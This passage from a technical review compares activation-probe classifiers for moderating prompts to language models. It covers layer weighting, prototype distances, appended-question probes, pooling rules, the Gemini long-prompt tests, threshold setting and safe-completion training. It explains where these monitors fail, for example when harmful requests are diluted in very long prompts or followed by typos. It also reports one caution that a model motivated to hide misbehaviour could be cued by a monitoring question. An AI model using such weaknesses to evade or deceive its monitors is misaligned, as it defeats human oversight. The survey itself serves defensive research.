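For example, if the layers' F1 scores range from 69 to 79, a layer that scores 77 gets α = 0.8. The worst layer gets 0 and drops out.

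Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from the seven datasets and varied each part of the design. For Llama 3.2 1B, η = 0.6 selects 571 of 32,706 numbers and gives an average F1 of 84.0, while η = 0.9 selects 4,214 and gives 85.8. Most of the numbers are therefore unnecessary, although using all 32,706 lowers F1 by only 0.1, to 85.7.

The method shows that the numbers called "safety neurons" are sufficient for classification, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to decide whether to refuse. When several numbers carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps can be close to arbitrary.

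Weighting the layers by α instead of equally raised average F1 across the seven datasets by about 1.3 points for each of two models. Between 40% and 50% of that gain came from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where F1 rose by 3.8 points for one model and 4.5 for the other. That dataset has only 1,344 training examples, the fewest of the seven. On the other datasets, the gain was usually a point or less.

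Jiao and colleagues also report that combining layers improves on the best single-layer probe by 8 points for Qwen3-4B. The classifiers in this comparison also differ in type, because the single-layer probes are linear and SIREN ends in a neural network. Training the same network on the best single layer would show how much of the gain comes from the additional layers.

### Comparing a prompt with class averages

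Chrabąszcz and colleagues' Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator checks prompts using the vector that each layer's MLP adds for the last token. It represents each class by an average activation instead of fitting a probe at every layer.

1. At each layer, it averages the vectors of the harmless training prompts to get μ₀ and those of the harmful ones to get μ₁. These averages are the prototypes.
2. It estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Both classes share this matrix.
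3. For a new prompt with vector h, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to each prototype: d(h, μ) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].
4. It converts the two distances into that layer's probability of harm: P = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁)).
5. It combines the layers as p = σ(w₁P₁ + … + w_L P_L). A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, so the method ignores those layers.

(The paper's formula for step 4 lacks the minus signs, which would favour the more distant class. The formula in step 5 also has no constant term, without which positive weights could never give a score below 0.5. The first is presumably a slip and the second an abbreviation.)

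The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 1. The harmless average is (0, 0), the harmful average is (6, 3), and a new prompt has the vector (6, 0). In Euclidean distance, the prompt is 6 from the harmless average and 3 from the harmful one, so it looks harmful. The Mahalanobis distance here divides each difference by its standard deviation, which puts the prompt 0.6 from the harmless average and 3 from the harmful one, so it looks harmless.

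Because the classes share one covariance matrix, the points equally far from both averages form a flat boundary. Each layer's classifier therefore divides the space as a linear probe does, in the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). It calculates this direction from the averages and a covariance estimate instead of learning it through thousands of small corrections, which may be why the method works with little data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got competitive results on WildGuardMix from 1,000 examples. With so few examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so they use a regularised estimate.

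They trained the method on WildGuardMix and averaged F1 over eight sets of prompts, changing the distance and the layers separately.

| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | last only | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean | several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | last only | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

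The choice of distance metric matters more than the number of layers. Switching to Mahalanobis distance at the last layer adds 6 to 10 points, and including the other layers then adds another 0.6 to 3.4. Mistral, whose most useful layers are in the middle, gains the most from using several layers, while OLMo2, whose most useful layers are the final ones, gains less than a point. Because the baseline uses only the last layer, which is not necessarily the best one, some of Mistral's improvement may come from no longer depending on a poor layer.

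The prototype method worked best with a small selection of layers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues got their best results with all of them. These findings may be compatible, because the prototype method takes a single probability from each layer, and neighbouring layers often give nearly the same one. Cunningham and colleagues' probe combines thousands of numbers from each layer, so it can use the information each layer adds.

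How the served model was trained also affects what a probe can detect. Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their method to OLMo2 7B at several stages of training. F1 rose from 54 after one billion tokens to 72 after 40 billion, then gained only about 6 more points by five trillion. Fine-tuning the model as an assistant then added about 10 points. In their other comparisons, models without assistant training did well on prompts like those in the training set but fell further behind assistant-trained models on unfamiliar ones.

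### Weighing tokens and layers by content

SIREN and the prototype method use the same layer weights for every text. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) use weights that depend on the text, and they weight tokens as well as layers. Their method first combines the token vectors within each layer into one summary vector. It then combines the layer summaries, including one for the starting vectors, into a single vector and applies a linear classifier to it.

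They tried three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one for tokens and for layers. The simplest takes a fixed average or maximum. The second is a scoring gate, which computes a weight for each vector x_i:

s_i = tanh(w·x_i), a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j), v = Σ_i a_i x_i

The function tanh maps each score s_i to a value between −1 and 1, the weights a_i add up to 1, and v is the weighted average. Each layer has its own learned vector w for its tokens, and the layer summaries share another. The third version adds a small attention layer before the pooling step, so that each vector can incorporate information from the others.

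The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The times are for processing a prompt and generating one token, which takes 26.4 milliseconds without a classifier.

| Way of combining | Added parameters | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on WildGuardMix | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 29.7 ms |
| Scoring gate | about 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 30.9 ms |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 40.3 ms |

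On ToxicChat, the three methods ranked in the same order for two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The attention version adds 52% to the time in this test, which is a lot for a probe. The share would be much smaller for a service that checks only the prompt, because the probe runs once and a reply of several hundred tokens takes far longer than the single token in the test. Each method changes how the classifier combines both tokens and layers, so the results do not show which matters more.

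Meyoyan and Del Corro also examined how the scoring gate weights the layers on ToxicChat. For toxic prompts that the classifier caught, the gate spread the weight over layers 17 to 28 (the model's final layer). For harmless prompts that the classifier passed, the gate put most of the weight on layers 27 and 28. They conclude that the signal is distributed over many layers.

The formula produces part of that spread. Because every score lies between −1 and 1, one weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another. With 29 layer summaries, no layer can receive more than about 21% of the weight, even if it alone contains all the useful information. The absence of a dominant layer therefore doesn't show that the useful information is spread across layers, though the differences between toxic and harmless prompts are still informative. The same limit applies to tokens, so in a prompt of 500 tokens, no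 token can receive more than about 1.5% of the weight.

### Reading at an appended question

All these methods use activations that the served model already computes to predict the next token. A developer can instead append a short question about the text, such as whether it contains violence, and read the activation at the end of the question. To predict the answer, the model has to draw the relevant information from the text through attention, so much of that information should be present at that position.

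The question must not influence the reply to the user. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) meets this requirement with a four-step procedure called a KV-cache fork. The procedure uses the key-value cache, where a service stores the intermediate results that attention needs from earlier tokens.

1. The served model processes the user's message and stores the results in the cache.
2. It processes the appended text, using the cache for everything before it.
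3. The probe reads the activation at the last appended token.
4. The service deletes the appended tokens from the cache, and the model generates its reply from the user's message alone.

A token's activations never depend on later tokens, so the appended text doesn't change the stored results for the message, and the user gets the same reply as without the check. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) use the same procedure with a 29-token instruction, which takes up a few megabytes of cache. They find that asking for a classification can improve results on unfamiliar datasets. They describe the layers they read as about two thirds of the way up, but in Llama 3.1 8B they use layer 31, which David and colleagues identify as the final layer. A late layer makes sense because the final layers at that position prepare the answer to the question.

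Appending text also makes a single-token probe less sensitive to small changes. David and colleagues found that a typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. A probe that reads the end of the user's message is therefore sensitive to typos in the last few words. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B, about three small errors per message, most of them near the end, cut the share of malicious prompts caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%. With the appended text, the probe read several tokens further past the same errors, and the loss was 0.6 percentage points instead of 12.

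### Plain probes, prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, compared probes with and without an appended question. They also tested probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in a form meant to be easier to interpret. All the methods used the same version of GPT-4o.

Their moderation data consist of 2,610 passages labelled by hand by experts, and they report results for harassment and violence. They kept 20% of the passages for testing, including 149 with harassment and 222 with violence. To see whether the findings hold beyond moderation, they added two other tasks: detecting wrong answers that the model itself had given to factual questions, with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and distinguishing positive from negative film reviews, with about 10,000 reviews.

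The plain probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation. For the prompted probe, Tillman and Mossing convert the conversation to plain text and place it in a new user message. They then ask the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the passage contains, for example, violence. The probe reads the last token of this new prompt. As a baseline without a probe, they ask the same question and compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

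A sparse autoencoder converts an activation h into a much longer vector z and then tries to reconstruct h from it:

z = TopK(E h + c), ĥ = D z + c′

E and D are learned matrices, and c and c′ are learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ and needs no labels. Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder has about 512,000 entries, called latents, and keeps 64 of them for each token. With so few kept, each latent should come to represent something specific, such as insults or legal language, though this isn't guaranteed. Tillman and Mossing trained the autoencoder on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

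To classify a passage, they take each latent's maximum over all tokens, so a latent counts if it is active anywhere. They fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. After training the autoencoder, they replace TopK with a fixed cut-off so that each latent can be computed on its own. A service then needs to compute only the 1,000 latents that the regression uses.

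Tillman and Mossing plot AUC against the number of positive training examples, so their findings are mainly about which curve is higher.

- The prompted probe beats the plain probe, and the gap is widest when training examples are few.
- With many examples, the autoencoder probe is about as good as the prompted one.
- Asking the model directly is a strong baseline, but every kind of probe can beat it with enough training data. The difference is largest for wrong answers to factual questions.
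- On film reviews with little training data, the autoencoder probe does worse than probes on the last token. The loss comes from taking the maximum over tokens, since an autoencoder probe on the last token alone does better.

Small gaps between the curves may be sampling error, because an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02 on a test set with 149 positive and 373 negative passages.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes only on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. They ran both tests for two categories of harm, which gave four comparisons. In all four, the prompted probe did at least as well on unfamiliar data as a plain probe with the same score on familiar data. The autoencoder probe did worse than a similarly matched plain probe in two. They note that earlier studies had also found that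 autoencoder probes generalise poorly.

Combining the methods helped little. A prompted autoencoder probe was not much better than either method alone, and neither was a classifier that used both the prompted probe's score and the model's own answer. The methods may extract the same information in different ways. The question makes the model collect evidence from many tokens at one position, while taking the maximum over tokens collects it afterwards. Taking the maximum of raw activations did not help, probably because a single number in a raw activation has no clear meaning by itself.

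Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when a service can spare the extra computation, and autoencoder probes when it can spare computation only for training. However, they report informally that a much smaller model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for moderation matches or slightly exceeds the best of these methods on the moderation tasks. They also caution that if a future model had an incentive to hide its own misbehaviour, a monitoring question could cue it to do so, which a plain probe would not.

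### When the reading costs extra computation

Placing the question after the text takes less compute than placing it before. If the question comes first, all the activations that follow can depend on it, so the model has to process the whole text again for each category of harm. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as putting it at both ends. The model can then process the text once and reuse the result for every category. But their method still requires a second pass over the conversation, because they reformat it and the stored results no longer apply. The cache fork avoids this pass by leaving the conversation as it is.

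*Prefix Probing* (2025) also appends short texts to a prompt. It estimates the added work as N × L tokens, where N is the number of texts and L is their average length. The prompt's length has little effect on this work, although each appended token still attends to all the stored prompt tokens. The table applies this reasoning to a 1,000-token conversation, with a separate 30-token question for each of eight categories.

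| What the classifier reads | Extra tokens the model processes |
|---|---|
| Existing activations, from any layers and tokens | 0 |
| Appended questions, with the cache rolled back | 8 × 30 = 240 |
| Appended questions on a reformatted copy | 1,000 + 8 × 30 = 1,240 |
| Questions that begin before the text | 8 × 1,030 = 8,240 |

For a single check of a long prompt, 240 tokens adds modestly to the length. Checking a response as it grows takes more computation, because the model has to process the questions again at each check. With one 30-token question after every 50 tokens of the response, the model processes 60% more tokens during generation. A probe on the existing activations can score every token without adding tokens.

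## Turning token scores into one decision

A probe that scores every token of a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,000 scores, but the service has to make one decision, whether to block the prompt or let it through. A pooling rule combines the token scores into a single score S, which the service compares with the threshold τ. The choice of rule matters most for long prompts, where a harmful request may take up a few dozen tokens out of hundreds of thousands.

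In the formulas below, z_t = w·h_t + b is the probe's raw score for token t, p_t = σ(z_t) is that score mapped to between 0 and 1, and n is the number of tokens.

### Averages, single tokens and maxima

The mean gives every token the same weight:

S = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n) / n

With a linear probe, averaging the raw token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a developer can train the probe on one stored vector per text. Scoring the tokens separately lets a person check which words raised the average, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the scores as a heat map of the text for this purpose.

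In a long text, a short harmful passage can barely move the mean score, just like a single odd token. The last-token rule, S = z_n, uses only the final token's score, so it relies on the model's attention to carry the relevant information to the end of the text.

The maximum, S = max_t z_t, does not dilute a harmful passage at all, however long the text. It also lets any single token trigger a flag. Smoothing the scores before taking the maximum is a compromise, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, do this with an exponential moving average:

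E_t = α p_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0, and S = max_t E_t

With α set to 0.5, the current token has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and so on, so the three most recent tokens have 87.5% of the weight. The probe is trained with the mean, and the moving average replaces the mean only at inference.

A rolling mean averages the scores in every window of m neighbouring tokens in the text and takes the highest average.

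Suppose five adjacent tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. In a second prompt, only one stray token scores 0.9. Neither prompt has a high score at its last token.

| Pooling rule | Five adjacent tokens at 0.9 | One stray token at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Maximum of moving average (α = 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.475 |
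| Best ten-token mean | 0.475 | 0.135 |

The moving average starts near 0.05 and climbs to 0.475, 0.69, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87 over the five high-scoring tokens. The best ten-token window contains all five, along with five ordinary tokens, so its average is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.475. (The example averages the squeezed scores to keep the arithmetic simple. Many probes average raw scores and squeeze the result, which would give 0.41 here.)

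With a threshold of 0.4, the moving average flags both prompts, while the ten-token mean flags only the one with five high-scoring tokens. If the stray token is a false alarm, the ten-token mean is better. But if a harmful passage raised only two adjacent tokens to 0.9, the ten-token mean would reach 0.22 and miss the passage, while the moving average would reach 0.69.

A wider window therefore protects better against stray tokens, but a harmful passage must be longer to get a high score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses a 40-token window, in which the five-token passage would score only 0.16. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a 16-token window.

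### Weights that depend on the text

Softmax pooling, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes, gives high-scoring tokens more weight in the average:

S = Σ_t a_t z_t, where a_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A temperature setting can move this rule closer to the mean or closer to the maximum. Attention pooling separates the two roles of the token score. One learned vector, the query q, determines how much a token counts, and another, the value vector v, determines whether it counts for or against harm. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first turns each activation h_t into a shorter vector y_t, and the probe then computes

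S = Σ_t e^(q·y_t) (v·y_t) / Σ_t e^(q·y_t)

An attention probe usually has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results.

Attention can give a harmful passage more weight, but length still dilutes it. In the earlier example, if q·y_t is 4 higher for the five tokens at 0.9 than for the others, each of the five gets e^4 ≈ 55 times as much weight as any other token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the five get 74% of the total weight and the pooled score is 0.68. In 1,000 tokens, they get 22% and the score is 0.23. In 100,000 tokens, they get 0.3% and the score is 0.052, close to that of a harmless prompt. To keep their share of the weight constant, the advantage of 4 would have to grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Training on short prompts does little to teach the probe such a large advantage.

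Attention pooling looks expensive for a growing text, because each new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues show that a service can update the result without going back to earlier tokens. For each head, it stores the current average A and the total weight Z. When a new token arrives with weight e^s and value v, the service adds e^s to Z and then moves A towards v by the fraction e^s / Z. (In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, to avoid numbers too large for the computer.)

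Their MultiMax probe removes the dilution by replacing each head's weighted average with a maximum:

S = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Each head h has its own value vector v_h and picks the token that scores highest on it, so a harmful request contributes the same amount in a short prompt as in a long one. But a longer harmless prompt has more chances of producing a spurious high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flag, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

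The maximum of rolling attention-weighted means combines attention with a window. For the w tokens that end at position t, the probe computes

r_t = Σ_j a_j (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j, and S = max_t r_t

where a_j is the attention weight of token j and both sums cover only the window. Kramár and colleagues use ten tokens and, by default, ten heads. Since only ten tokens compete for the weight, the length of the prompt no longer dilutes anything.

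How well this rule resists stray tokens depends on the attention weights learned in training. With equal weights, the rule is a plain rolling mean, and the stray token in the example produces a score of 0.135. If that token had the same attention advantage of 4 as before, it would get 86% of the weight in its window, and the score would be 0.78.

### Which rule suits which kind of content

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. This task depends on context. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best rules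 only on a dataset of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in those dialogues depend on specific words, while elsewhere they depend on the whole conversation. The mean worked best when there were few training examples.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons and got the opposite result for the mean. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the served model. Taking the maximum of a moving average of the same trained probe's scores worked better, performing between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the served model. A last-token probe did about as well, but only because they appended a question about biological weapons to the text.

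Longer answers also favour the maximum over the mean in a related task, detecting made-up statements. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares answers limited to 256 tokens with answers limited to 1,024. The maximum had a higher AUC than the mean in all six comparisons. As the limit rose, its lead grew for two of the three models, from 8.1 to 12.1 points in the clearest case, but shrank slightly for the third.

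Harmless text full of technical terms is harder for any rule that takes a maximum. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of the Gemini rolling probe on three open models. They measured log-space AUROC, which here is the average share of harmful items caught as the false positive rate goes from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Guessing scores about 2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rolling probe scored 93% when the harmless texts were ordinary chatbot conversations. When the harmful and harmless texts were both biology conversations, it scored 20%, while softmax pooling scored 54%.

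He et al. average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one suspicious term cannot decide the outcome. They also penalize uneven scores in harmless texts during training. With both changes, the classifier scored 68% on the biology conversations.

The explanation is less convincing than the result, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A stray token therefore raises 16 windows, and all of the top eight can contain it. In the example, the average of the top eight equals the maximum, 0.10. The new rule may instead help by changing what the probe learns, since each training example now adjusts eight windows equally. On chemistry data, replacing an earlier softmax-weighted loss with the new rule raised the score on Llama 3.1 from 78.9% to 81.0%, but the standard deviation between training runs was 2.8 points.

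A probe trained with one rule also may not work with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests a direction fitted to last tokens by applying it to every token and keeping the maximum score. This lowered the AUC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. Activations in the middle of a text can differ systematically from those at the end, so weights fitted to the end may not separate the classes in the middle. A probe trained on all tokens might still do well with the maximum.

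### The Gemini test on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues provide the most direct test of pooling on long prompts. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They trained on long prompts in only one comparison.

The team built harmless long prompts by adding the contents of related software repositories to ordinary coding requests. These prompts average over 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, the team placed harmful requests at the start of similar material, at the end, or just before the last repository. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006% of a prompt this long.

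The small networks in most of these probes start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data give different probes. The team trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. It also set the threshold using validation data, which contained only short prompts.

| Probe and pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
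|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and plain attention dilute the scores of harmful tokens in long prompts, so they flag almost nothing there, whether or not the prompt is harmful. On short attacks, the mean misses 13.7% and plain attention misses 10.0%, which is close to the selected probe's 8.6%. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore not notice the problem.

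Probes that take a maximum over single tokens or a few tokens instead flag too many harmless long prompts, partly because the team set the threshold on short prompts. A harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has a higher maximum score than one with 1,000. A probe that flags 82% of the harmless prompts and misses no attacks may still give the attacks higher scores. In that case, a higher threshold for long prompts would help. The published error rates don't show whether the attacks score higher, because each rate was measured at a single threshold.

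The selected probe does well on both counts, but its miss rate is uncertain. The published percentages match seven misses in a test set of 231 long attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%. The paper lists a sample size of 1,718 for this set, but its description of the filtering leaves only 436 attacks that do not overlap with the training data.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, so attention pooling can handle them. But it took 22 times the resources, mainly because of the size of the activations. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, with two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would fill 7.4 gigabytes. The team could no longer keep the training set in its processors' memory and had to build software to move the data in and out. A developer might accept that increase when training one probe, but it is much harder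 to accept in a search over thousands of designs, which the team also ran.

It ran that search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at variants of MultiMax by itself. The best one missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the harmless long prompts. Its training prompts were short, but the search scored designs partly on long prompts, which gave it an advantage over the hand-made designs.

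Without the change in length, the rolling rule has no clear benefit. For probes trained on public classification datasets using Gemma 2 9B, the median AUC was 0.983 with plain attention and 0.979 with rolling attention.

### Overall error in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted average of nine error rates. Four are false positive rates on harmless prompts, both ordinary ones and ones that closely resemble harmful prompts. The other five are miss rates on short, long and multi-turn attacks and on two sets of attacks rewritten to avoid detection.

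According to the paper, missed attacks have a weight of 5, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 instead. The last column of the table shows the totals recalculated from the published error rates with a weight of 5.

| Classifier | Overall error as published | Recalculated with a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 4.2% |
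| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 2.64% | 4.3% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 6.7% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 8.63% | 8.5% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 38.14% | 35.5% |

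In their table, Kramár and colleagues report a lower overall error for both Flash and Pro than for the rolling probe with MultiMax in use, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. With the stated weight of 5, the probe would beat Pro but still not Flash. It beats Flash Lite either way. Combining the selected probe with Flash gives a lower error than either alone.

The differences at the top of the table are small compared with the uncertainty. When the team resampled its 100 seeds to simulate repeating the whole selection, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time and the version that uses MultiMax 48% of the time. It beat the linear probes every time and plain attention in more than 99% of cases. The selected probe had a higher error than the MultiMax version, but the team chose it because the MultiMax version's results varied much more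 between seeds.

Picking the best of 100 seeds instead of a typical one lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 for the median design. With typical seeds, the best design's error was nearly 4 points lower than the linear mean probe's. Most of the improvement therefore came from the probe's design, so a developer with little computing power could try fewer seeds without losing much.

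The ranking for a given service also depends on how often it receives long prompts. The average gives harmless long prompts the same weight as ordinary short ones, whatever their share of real traffic. For MultiMax with 20 heads, the error rate on harmless long prompts contributes 36 of the 38.14 points. A service that limits prompts to a few thousand tokens would avoid these errors and might rank the probes quite differently.

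### Choosing the threshold

A text's score is rarely the probability that a text from live traffic is harmful, so a score above 0.5 is not by itself a good reason to flag it. Suppose half the training texts are harmful and the scores are correct probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one that the text is harmful. If only one text in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.0009.

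If the scores were correct for live traffic, the costs of the two errors would determine the threshold. With a missed attack C times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag a text when

p > 1 / (1 + C)

For C = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001. Real scores are seldom accurate enough as probabilities for this calculation to work. In a shorter account of their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes. Pooling adds to the problem, because the highest of many token scores is no longer an estimate of any one probability.

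Developers therefore choose the threshold from measured error rates on data that the probe has not seen in training. Kramár and colleagues try different thresholds on their validation data and keep the one that minimises

error(τ) = Σ_i w_i e_i(τ) / Σ_i w_i

Here e_i(τ) is the error rate on dataset i at threshold τ, and w_i is its weight (as before, 50 for ordinary prompts, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives). The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, so the hard-negative weight had no effect on the threshold. Lowering the threshold was worthwhile as long as it caught more than 10 extra percentage points of attacks for each extra point of false positives.

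An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which raised the required gain to 50 points. The table shows how the rolling probe's results changed. Some of the change may come from a different seed, since the weights also affect which seed is chosen.

| Error rate of the rolling attention probe | Weight of 1 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
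| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |

The team raised the weight because the initial miss rates were extremely high. The higher weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks but more than tripled the false alarms. Which weight is better depends on what happens after a flag. A refusal affects the user directly, while a second check by a larger classifier mostly adds computation.

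A simpler method is to fix the share of ordinary traffic that the service may flag. The developer scores a large sample of ordinary conversations and sets the threshold so that the chosen share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues do this with a share of 0.1%. The method needs no harmful examples to set the threshold, and it lets a developer compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales by how many attacks each catches.

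The sample has to be large because only its highest scores determine the threshold. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, only ten score above a threshold set at the top 0.1%, so by chance the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%.

Some published tests avoid this difficulty by choosing the threshold on the test data. He and colleagues, for example, report how many harmful texts a probe catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in each test set. This is a fair way to compare pooling rules, but a live service has to set its threshold before the traffic arrives. The Gemini study tested its probes under this harder condition, and many failed on long prompts.

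Even a large sample gives the right threshold only if it resembles the service's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag the same share of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic one refused nearly twice as many queries as the other.

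## Checking the prompt, the response or the whole exchange

A service can apply its threshold to the score of the prompt, the response or the whole exchange. The choice affects how soon the service can act and which harms it will miss.

| Check | Input | Earliest action | Added delay | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt and earlier turns | Before the response starts | Almost none for a probe | How the served model will answer |
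| Complete response | Finished response | After the last token | The whole generation time | The question |
| Streaming response | Response so far | After any token | None, or one batch of tokens | The question and the rest of the response |
| Streaming exchange | Prompt and response so far | Before the response starts, then after any token | None, or one batch of tokens | The rest of the response |

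A separate guard model must itself process the prompt. It can do this while the served model starts to answer, but the service must then hold back the answer until the guard model has classified the prompt.

### Stopping at the prompt

If a service blocks a harmful prompt before the model responds, no part of a harmful response can reach the user. Blocking also saves computation, as Wu and colleagues mention, but not much when harmful prompts are rare. A service that blocks one prompt in 1,000 saves about 0.1% of its generation work if those prompts would have received answers of average length.

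The main objection concerns dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues that choosing only between answering and refusing works especially badly in biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer can be safe while a detailed one helps an attacker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts that request the same technical data about igniting a material used in fireworks. One is worded like an engineering exercise and the other like a request for instructions. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full and refused the second.

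A prompt classifier has the same difficulty. The user's purpose is often impossible to infer from the wording, which is also easy to change.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI's response was to change the training of the served model. With safe-completions, the model learns to be as helpful as the policy allows, and the training judges what it writes instead of whether it correctly refused. In a preliminary stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

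r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets s = 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a useful alternative. The scores in this table are invented to show how the product works for a dual-use question.

| Response | h | s | r |
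|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Adding borderline detail to the general answer multiplies helpfulness by 1.5 but safety by 0.5, so the reward falls. If the safety score is zero, more helpfulness cannot make up for it.

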